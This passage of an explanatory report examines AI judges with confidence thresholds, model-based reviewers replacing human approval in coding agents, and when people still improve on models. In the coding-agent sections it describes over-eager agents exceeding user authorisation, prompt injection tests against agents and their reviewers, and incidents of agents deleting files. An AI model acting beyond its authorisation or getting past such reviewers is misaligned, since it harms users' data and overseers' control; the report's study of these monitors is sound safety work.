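The guarantee concerns agreement with people, who can also be wrong. In one of Jung and colleagues' examples, Mistral-7B and all the human annotators preferred a longer description of the inventor Nikola Tesla to one that called him only a great electrical engineer, although the longer one refers to him as "she". It may still be the better answer, but the agreement doesn't show whether its facts are right. The same calculation works with a factual answer key, and Wu and colleagues apply Jung's method of setting thresholds to cascades that answer questions.

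The target also applies to the average over all verdicts. A judge could be right on 98% of short summaries and 70% of long ones and still meet the target, if long ones are rare enough.

A replication with newer open judges had worse results. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran Jung's method with two cascades on four datasets, at a target of 85%. At least 90% of runs should have met the target, but this happened in only two of the eight combinations of cascade and dataset, and in the worst one only 37% of runs did. Training a separate confidence estimator on about 3,000 extra examples for each dataset raised the success rate in all eight combinations, but still only two reached 90%.

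The researchers blame Jung's assumption that the error rate falls as confidence rises, which often doesn't hold. That explanation seems incomplete. The method tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, so badly ordered confidence should make it stop early and judge fewer pairs, without breaking the guarantee. A difference between labelled and new cases can't be the reason, because both came from random splits of the same data. Small test sets or details of how the researchers ran the procedure may account for some of the shortfall. An operator should test the thresholds on more labelled cases before relying on them.

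Confidence becomes less reliable when a judge has to pick the best of many candidates, as in best-of-n. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a stricter confidence threshold led to lower agreement with people than a looser one. When Qwen2.5-72B judged summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons with 5 candidates and 34% with 20. A random order would give 50%.

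Li and colleagues propose a remedy with two stages. Software first makes a shortlist that contains the human favourite with probability $1-\alpha$. The judge then picks a winner from the shortlist only if the lead over the runner-up is large enough to keep the error rate within the shortlist below $\varepsilon$. The pick agrees with people at least $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)$ of the time, or about 90% if both error rates are 5%. This also assumes that the shortlist doesn't miss the favourite more often when the lead is large. Li and colleagues found support for this assumption in their data but can't guarantee that it holds elsewhere.

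### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

All these thresholds depend on future cases resembling the labelled ones. Suppose an insurer's system wrongly decides 2% of the ordinary claims it accepts and 20% of the storm claims. If one accepted claim in six is for storm damage, the overall error rate is 5%. After a hurricane, half of the accepted claims are for storm damage and the rate rises to 11%, although the model and the threshold have not changed.

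When the labelled pairs and the new pairs contained responses from different chatbots, over 90% of runs of Jung's method still met every target tested. The cascade judged fewer pairs, 55.4% instead of 63.2% at the 85% target. This was a mild change, because the conversations still came from the same website and the judges stayed the same.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested larger changes on small models that choose from a list of options, for example to route a customer's message. The new cases came from other subject areas, had different proportions of each answer, fitted none of the options, or came with a reworded list. They set thresholds much as Jung and colleagues did, for a 10% error rate at 90% confidence. With a trained error predictor as the signal, the error rate exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, whereas a valid guarantee would allow about 2.7 on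 average. With the model's highest option probability as the signal, it exceeded the target in 5 to 15 tests. A better signal therefore reduced how often the target was missed, but Saeed and colleagues emphasise that no guarantee is possible for changes the labelled data don't cover.

The operator can watch for some changes without labels. Saeed and colleagues compared how often the model chose each option in the latest 50 cases with how often it usually chose it. This test detected 95% to 99% of changes in the proportions of answers, while tests based on confidence or on the text of the cases missed them. After an alarm, their system switches to a stricter threshold. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends monitoring for drift and then resetting the thresholds, which takes little computation but requires recent human labels.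 *CS-WCP* (2026), which develops guarantees for an uncertain mix of cases, warns that even a valid guarantee doesn't establish that a judge is accurate or unbiased.

Monitoring the model's outputs can't detect a change in the right answers. If a pharmacy changes its Sunday hours, customers ask the same questions and the model gives the same replies with the same confidence, but the replies are now wrong. The operator would find this out only by continuing to label a random sample of cleared cases.

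## What happened when coding tools replaced human approval with a model's review?

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. An agent can do serious damage, such as deleting a database, so both products used to ask the user for approval before risky actions. In 2026, both companies introduced a second model to review these requests in the user's place. OpenAI's agent, Codex, can send requests to this model, and Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, does so by default.

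In these systems, software flags an action for review if it falls into a category that needs approval, such as using the network. It doesn't compute a confidence signal. The reviewing model then allows or blocks the action. If it allows a dangerous action, the log shows that action as approved, so the error is unmarked, like those in the ledger of 1,000 cases.

### Approval fatigue

People who get many similar requests in a row tend to start approving them without reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the search company Perplexity consider it a core weakness of human approval.

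Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Their efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

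The approval prompts also give users little to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the agent had automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. So a model often replaces a reviewer who has stopped reading the prompts or couldn't have understood the request.

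### How Codex routes a request

OpenAI released its replacement in April 2026, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain the reasons for it. The main agent's job is to finish the task, so it has an incentive to treat an approval step as one more obstacle. A separate agent that only has to approve or deny doesn't have that incentive. The developer documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, describes the route:

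1. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can typically read files, edit the project folder and run local commands. None of this needs approval.
2. When an action would cross the boundary, for example by connecting to a website, Codex requests approval.
3. The reviewer, a second Codex agent, receives the request and a compact transcript. The transcript includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and the relevant commands with their outputs, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning.
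4. The reviewer approves or denies the action and gives a reason. After a denial, the main agent has to find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user.

Codex interrupts the current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can override a denial for one retry, but the reviewer checks that retry too and may deny it again. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex also denies an action if the reviewer times out or returns a malformed verdict.

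Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's staff. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. The other three ended in a question to the user. Under manual approval, users would have faced 720 questions.

The snapshot measures how rarely Codex interrupts people, but provides little evidence about safety. It doesn't include how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous or how many denials were justified. In a separate sample, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had also approved. At that rate, it would deny six or seven of 720 requests even if users would have approved them all, so all seven denials could have been false alarms.

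Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary use, so Trębacz and colleagues measured safety mainly on artificial cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of over-eager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted by sending data somewhere, weakening security or doing something irreversible. For three kinds of prompt injection attack, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, it denied 99.3% of the resulting actions. The figure falls to 90.2% when other kinds are included, such as deleting or altering data, though the researchers thought most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block.

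A miss rate of about one in ten may be acceptable for actions that are rare and easy to undo. OpenAI states that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and its own testers found cases where the reviewer approved commands it should have stopped. The reviewer at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting, and more powerful models did better in the same evaluations.

### Two stages in Claude Code

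Anthropic launched its version, auto mode, in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plans, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, according to Hall's *PSA* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps on those plans would follow. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), while scripts that run without a user still started in manual mode.

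Auto mode allows file reads and edits inside the project folder without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which at launch ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the outputs of the agent's commands and also its explanations, so that the agent can't get an action approved by arguing for it. Codex's reviewer receives both the outputs and the explanations. In Anthropic's tests, adding them made the classifier worse at catching over-eager actions.

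The classifier is a small cascade with two stages. In the first, the model answers with a single token, block or allow, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Actions it allows then run. If it blocks an action, the same model reconsiders the same material, using more compute to write out its reasoning, and this second verdict determines whether the action runs.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If there is no user to ask, it ends the session.

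Anthropic's engineers measured false alarms (harmless actions that the classifier blocks) and misses (dangerous ones that it allows) after each stage:

| Test set | Measure | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real over-eager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

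The second stage can only clear alarms, since it never examines an action that the first stage allowed. It cleared about 95% of the false alarms. On the 52 over-eager actions, the share of correct alarms that it also cleared was

$$\frac{0.17-0.066}{1-0.066}\approx 11\%.$$

Suppose 20 of 10,000 actions are dangerous and these rates apply. The first stage flags about 848 harmless actions and 19 dangerous ones. The second stage clears 808 of the harmless ones and two of the dangerous ones, which are cases of error laundering. The second stage is worthwhile if a dangerous action does less damage, on average, than about 390 unnecessary blocks.

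A practical reason to accept some laundering here is that a stricter classifier could stop fewer dangerous actions if it returns users to manual approval, where they approve nearly everything. With 8.5% false alarms, a session would reach the twenty blocks that trigger this return after about 235 actions. With 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 actions.

The 17% comes from about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. Extra reasoning can't supply information that only the user has, as with the customer's two open orders. Anthropic's engineers tried to fix the problem by rewording the instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

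### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare auto mode with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

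The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts imply the following breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks, and blocking every command that either the testers or auto mode stopped, would have raised the total only from 937 to 943. The testers stopped 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have stopped about 16, so the commands that the model missed were probably harder for people to spot as well.

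Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't be the main reason testers did poorly, since they approved 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have already been in the habit of clicking "approve" at work, found the raw commands hard to read, or cared little about a codebase that wasn't theirs. Knowing they were being evaluated should, if anything, have made them more careful.

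The study has no matching figure for false alarms. A reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% must be considered alongside auto mode's low false alarm rate, which Anthropic measured separately on other data. The study's commands were also "clearly dangerous", whereas judging the 52 real over-eager actions often depended on knowing what the user had authorised. This may partly explain why auto mode caught 89% of the commands but 83% of the over-eager actions, though Anthropic also changed the classifier between the two tests.

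Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts the fatigue argument. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that auto mode would have allowed 11% of dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

### A stream of prompts and a few hard cases

The testers had to find one dangerous command in a stream of routine ones. But an operator who escalates uncertain cases wants a person to judge a small number of cases that software has already picked out, which the study did not test.

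*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that the number of requests should be part of the design, because each one uses up some of the reviewer's attention. A system that asks for more approvals can therefore be less safe. The testers' results show how this could happen. Suppose an agent makes 500 requests in a session, 20 of them dangerous, and the user stops 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 requests and 5% after that. If the dangerous requests are spread evenly, a user who reviews all 500 stops 1.2 of them on average. If a filter instead selects 50 requests that include 15 of the dangerous ones and lets the rest run, the user stops 2.6 on average, about twice as many, while reviewing a tenth of the requests.

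At a 17% success rate, though, at least 17 of the 20 dangerous actions go ahead either way. Selecting cases makes human review useful only if people examine a rare, well-explained request much more carefully than the testers examined requests at the start of their sessions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which hints that people might. But users may reject a plan because they would prefer another design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they detect danger.

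### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions with manual approval to those in auto mode, using data from May and June 2026. All the sessions came from users who had agreed to let the company use their data, and Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged every one. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant production-level damage, such as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

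This evidence comes from actual work, unlike the tester study, but it is weaker in other ways. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags in each mode. Suppose people run the same number of sessions in both modes, and 63 sessions in each contain serious harm. If the pipeline flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the harm is equal. That could happen if attempts that auto mode blocked also triggered flags. Anthropic does not report the share of all sessions with serious harm, which would allow a direct comparison of the two modes.

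Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional at the time. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. If users followed similar advice in May, the manual sessions involved riskier work.

The 2.4% figure may also be too low because a model did the grading. Auto mode's most common mistake was to treat an action as authorised when the user had not authorised it. A grader that made the same mistake would record the action as requested and leave the session out of the 2.4%. Models from one company often share errors, and Anthropic does not report checking the grades against human ones.

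### Tests by other organisations

Anthropic commissioned two outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of Apollo's attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of these attacks, so the improvement was not limited to known examples.

Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review on. This gap seems to come mostly from the models doing the work rather than from the reviewers. With all permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, compared with 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had very few successful attacks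 left to prevent, whereas Codex's reviewer prevented about two thirds of them. Trajectory Labs left out the protections built into each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

The first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), was much less favourable. It tested auto mode in April on 128 server maintenance tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the request left open how far the agent could go. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authorisation. More than a third of the 253 were file edits inside the project, which the classifier is designed not to review.

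Of the 160 actions that did reach the classifier, it blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks its verdict carried almost no information about whether an action was authorised.

Ji and colleagues stress that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, while the 17% comes from actions in real sessions. They also tested an early version of auto mode, months before it became the default. But ambiguous requests matter most to an operator who wants to escalate uncertain cases, and asking the user would resolve them better than a second model's guess.

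Outsiders can't easily repeat such tests on newer versions. *Ajar* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not released auto mode's source code, so its researchers had to measure it inside Claude Code and obtained results for fewer actions than with other defences. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) used auto mode for comparison, but with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its figures don't apply to the product Anthropic ships. To give the approver more evidence, the paper proposes running the command in an environment that can undo it, so that the approver can examine what the command did before deciding whether to keep the result.

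The reviewers described here come from the same company as the agent they check, so another option is to add a reviewer from a different company. GitHub tested this for code review, which involves finding bugs in a proposed change rather than approving commands. On 219 changes with a budget of 3 dollars per review, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model setup, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). This is a modest gain at equal cost, and the two models still missed about a third of the critical bugs.

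### Incidents and the approvals that remain

Coding agents continued to destroy files in 2026. In July, an investor reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of his home directory during a cleanup task in Codex, according to AI Incident Database's *OpenAI Codex*. OpenAI later confirmed reports of unauthorised deletions and said it was adding safeguards. TechRadar's *I broke something* describes a Claude agent that deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the developer recovered most of his data from other records.

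None of these reports establishes whether a person, a model or nobody had approved the deletion, so they aren't evidence for or against automated review. Most teams couldn't tell who approved their own agents' actions either, since only 20% of the developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited what their agents did. The paper recommends keeping such records and adding ways to undo an agent's actions so that safety doesn't depend on catching every mistake beforehand.

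Both companies still leave some decisions to people. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every request, and in its August announcement it recommends that users review high-stakes production changes themselves.

The team that builds Claude Code divides its own code changes by risk, according to *まだPRで疲弊してるの？* on the Japanese news site @IT. Models review every change. A classifier then decides how many people must approve it: none for low-risk changes such as documentation, one for ordinary product changes and two for the riskiest code. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team later reversed fell by over 40%. Better models or better tests could also have caused that fall, and the reversal figure excludes mistakes that nobody noticed.

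## When is a person still the better destination?

OpenAI and Anthropic now let a model review many of their coding agents' risky actions, but they still leave some decisions to people. An operator with a queue of flagged cases also has to decide which ones to send to a person. A person may be the better choice because they make different mistakes from the model, have information it lacks, or have the authority to decide. An operator can use labelled cases to measure how much the difference in mistakes affects accuracy. Private information or authority can make a person the right choice even if the model is better at the task.

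### Corrections minus new mistakes

Suppose an operator has 200 flagged cases and the first model got half of them wrong. The table compares a stronger model with two possible reviewers.

| Destination | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 50 | 5 | 45 | 145 |
| Careful person | 70 | 20 | 50 | 150 |
| Less careful person | 70 | 30 | 40 | 140 |

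Both people correct 20 more errors than the stronger model, but only the careful one is a better destination, because the other changes too many correct answers to wrong ones. An operator who counted only corrections would choose the person in both cases.

If the new answer always replaces the old one, the net gain is the destination's accuracy minus the first model's accuracy on these cases, so it doesn't matter whether people and models fail on the same cases. Different mistakes help only when something can choose between the answers. Suppose the careful person and the stronger model err independently, both on the 100 cases the first model got wrong and on the 100 it got right. At least one of them is then right on 85 of the first hundred and 99 of the second, so a perfect judge who saw both answers would get 184 cases right, compared with 150 for the person alone.

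Suppose a newer model gets 175 of the 200 right while the person still gets 150. Replacing the model's answers with the person's would leave 25 fewer right answers. The person can still help by checking the model's answers and overruling some of them. As with longer reasoning, this raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. If the model's accuracy is $a$, the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects must be more than $a/(1-a)$ times the share of its right answers that the person spoils.

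This break-even ratio is 2.6 for the model that got 145 right, 7 for the newer one, and 19 for a model with 95% accuracy. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the newer model's errors and spoils 2% of its right answers adds 6.5 right answers on average. If the same reviewer spoils 6%, the review loses slightly more right answers than it adds. As models overtake people, human review keeps its value only if people still catch errors that the model misses and can recognise right answers.

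### Pairing a person with a model

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether a person and a model make a better pair than two people or two models. They took 1,200 photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens, and distorted each at four strengths. 145 people classified 200 images each and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers, which are much older and simpler than today's language models, gave a probability for every category. Software then combined the answers in pairs, so nobody saw anyone else's answer.

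The researchers estimated how strongly the underlying confidence scores of two classifiers moved together. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a model, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two models. To see why this matters, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ measure how far each member of a pair typically scores the right category above the wrong ones, in units of random noise, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. The pair's accuracy rises with

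$$r=\sqrt{\frac{a_1^2+a_2^2-2\rho\,a_1a_2}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

Two equally able members have a combined ability of $a\sqrt{2/(1+\rho)}$, where $a$ is the ability of each and $\rho$ is their correlation, so a less correlated pair does better. If their abilities are far apart, adding the weaker member may help less than adding a second strong one, even one highly correlated with the first. With correlations close to those in the data, a person who classifies 60% of images correctly and a model form the best pair when the model's accuracy is between about 45% and 82%. Above 82%, two such models do better than the person and one model.

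Confidence ratings made the mixed pairs more accurate because they help determine whose answer to trust on each image. On the most distorted images, adding the person's three-level rating to the model's probabilities raised accuracy from 70.7% to 72.2%. An operator who sends cases to reviewers can collect such a rating with almost no extra work.

Language models and physicians also seem to complement each other. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written patient cases and 40,762 responses from physicians on an online platform. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed five possible diagnoses for the same cases. Software translated all the diagnoses into a standard medical vocabulary and gave each one 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second and so on. It weighted these points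 by the past accuracy of the physician or model that proposed the diagnosis, then ranked the diagnoses by their totals.

Four of the five models outperformed the average physician, but adding one physician's list of diagnoses improved every model's results. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time.

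For the best model, these ranges imply that in about 10% of all cases a physician had the right diagnosis and the model missed it, while in about 25% the model had it and the physician missed it, so giving every case to one physician instead of the model would have made the results worse. Combining their lists improved the results because wrong diagnoses are spread over tens of thousands of disorders, so a diagnosis that appears on both lists is probably right. Two models were more likely to agree on a wrong diagnosis than a model and a physician were, which fits the evidence that models share errors.

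These models are now old, and a newer one would presumably miss fewer diagnoses that physicians could add. The platform's editors may also have preferred instructive cases to routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in real clinics.

### When people see the model's answer first

Both studies used a formula to combine independent answers. In most workplaces, a person instead reads the model's suggestion and then decides, which tends to work less well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published from January 2020 to June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

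The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One group of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental setup and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI alone. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

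The meta-analysis is weaker evidence against escalation than it may seem. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, whereas escalation sends a person only the flagged cases. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was a gain of 0.22, but the margin of error runs from a sizeable loss to a large gain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also cautions that most of the experiments used simple classifiers, so the effect sizes may not apply to current systems.

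Trials with doctors show a similar difficulty in benefiting from language models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through patient cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points above the group without access.

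A more careful procedure helped in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the model each assessed the case independently, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% accuracy when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either collaborative group. The trial therefore shows that the procedure improves clinicians' diagnoses, but it provides no evidence that clinicians improve the model's.

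Part of the problem may be that people count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a working paper from Northwestern University's Kellogg School, analyses what happens when people treat a model's advice as independent of what they already know. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia because of a chest scan report, and the model suggests pneumonia after reading the same report. Their agreement adds little evidence, but the doctor may feel much surer, which can cancel the benefit of the advice.

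### Tests with newer models

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues came closest to testing escalation itself. More than 420 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered questions on general knowledge, long documents, specialist science and detecting deception. The model answered each question 20 times, and both the people and the model stated their confidence. Several routing rules then chose between the model's answer and the majority answer of about three to five people.

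On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best rule for routing questions between them reached 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing would have reached about 78%. The rules captured very little of this possible gain because the model's confidence did not show where people would do better. On the deception tests, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to distinguish a gain of 0.4 points from no gain.

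Xu and colleagues looked separately at the 122 test questions on which the model was least confident. The model got 37.7% of them right and unaided people got 28.4%, so sending all of them to people would have lowered accuracy. Combining the model's and people's answers by confidence did better than either alone in the analysis of individual responses, but the improvement was not significant for majority votes.

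Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, raised their accuracy on these questions to 38.3%. Most of the improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people gained 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which was not significant. Participants often settled on the first suggestion even when the second was right. Such a reviewer is of little use by the break-even ratio, because agreeing with a right answer adds nothing to the model's output.

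The participants were not specialists, and some of the questions need a doctorate to answer. The results therefore apply more to crowd workers than to an experienced claims handler or physician. However, in one of the deception tests, people noticed manipulative behaviour that the model missed, while the model was better at spotting technical threats. An operator could route cases by type instead of confidence, but would need labelled cases to learn which types to send to people.

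A lack of labelled cases also limits what people can safely do with a model's answers. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who has an estimate of some quantity and sees a model's estimate, but doesn't know how accurate the model is. Let $\delta$ be the lowest plausible covariance between the model's estimate and the truth, and $\gamma$ the highest plausible covariance between the person's error and the model's. Giving the model's estimate some weight is certain to reduce the average squared error only if

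$$\gamma<\delta\,\frac{\text{variance of the person's error}}{\text{variance of the person's estimates}}.$$

If a fifth of the variation in the person's estimates is error, the shared error has to stay below a fifth of $\delta$. A precise expert can therefore be sure of a benefit only if the model's errors are nearly uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the expert's own. Someone who knows the track record of both from a labelled sample can benefit from any new information in the model's estimate, even if the model's and the expert's errors are positively correlated.

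Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. In forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.22, and combining the forecasts reduced the squared error by about 3%. Instructing the model to reason against the likely consensus lowered the correlation to −0.34. The combined error then fell by about 6%, even though the model's own forecasts became less accurate. None of the other prompts made the correlation negative.

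On a larger set of questions about future events, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.96, but this figure is hard to interpret because unpredictable events raise it on their own. If two forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it happens, both are off by 30 points, even if 70% was the best possible forecast. The squared errors are also strangely high, at 0.51 for people and 0.45 for the model. Answering 50% to every yes/no question would score 0.25, so the forecasts or outcomes may have been coded incorrectly.

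Two other tests from 2026 gave opposite results on whether adding a person helps. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports on a tournament in forecasting the success of new ventures, where combining the best human expert's predictions with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than Gemini alone. By contrast, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found a clear gain from involving a person in inventory decisions. A standard planning algorithm made a recommendation, a language model built on it, and a person made the final choice. This team scored about 10% higher than the better of two smaller teams, which paired the algorithm with either a person or a language model. So a person can still improve on a recent model's decisions, at least on some tasks, but an operator can't assume that adding one will help.

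### Asking the person who has the information

All of these studies treat the person as a second judge of the same evidence. A second judge can't help with the shop customer who has two open orders, since only she knows which one she wants to cancel.

The cost threshold for flagged cases also determines when the system should ask the person making a request what she means. Here, the relevant probability is that the system has interpreted her request correctly, rather than that its answer is right. If a wrong cancellation costs 20 dollars and a question costs the equivalent of 1 dollar in delay and annoyance, the system should ask unless that probability is above 95%. If two orders are equally likely, asking saves 9 dollars on average compared with guessing.

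The question also has to separate the possible meanings. If a customer has one order for a coat and another for a kettle, the system should ask "Do you want to cancel the coat or the kettle?" because the customer would answer yes to "Do you really want to cancel your order?" whichever one they meant. If the two orders are identical and neither has shipped, the system doesn't need to ask, since cancelling either one does no harm. Customers who get many unnecessary questions may start answering without reading, much as users of coding tools do with approval prompts.

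Preferences can be harder to obtain than facts, because people may not have formed them yet. Someone who asks for "a nice hotel near the station" may not know how much more she would pay for a quiet room until she sees two prices. A stronger model can work out which trade-off matters and present the options, but she should be the one to choose.

### Decisions that need a person's authority

A model may correctly conclude that a late refund would be fair, but someone at the shop still needs the authority to grant it, however accurate the model is. An organisation can let software approve small refunds and reserve large ones for a manager, though the law limits what it can delegate for some decisions.

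In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The article allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The GDPR therefore sometimes requires a person in the decision itself and sometimes only when somebody asks for one, and sending the case to a stronger model does not satisfy either requirement.

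Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require providers to design these systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't require a person to make every decision, so an operator could comply and still let a model handle most flagged cases.

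These rules put a person in the process but don't improve that person's judgement. If reviewers approve nearly everything, as the testers of coding agents did, the organisation's error rate will be roughly the same as the model's, even with human sign-off.

### A stronger model first and a person last

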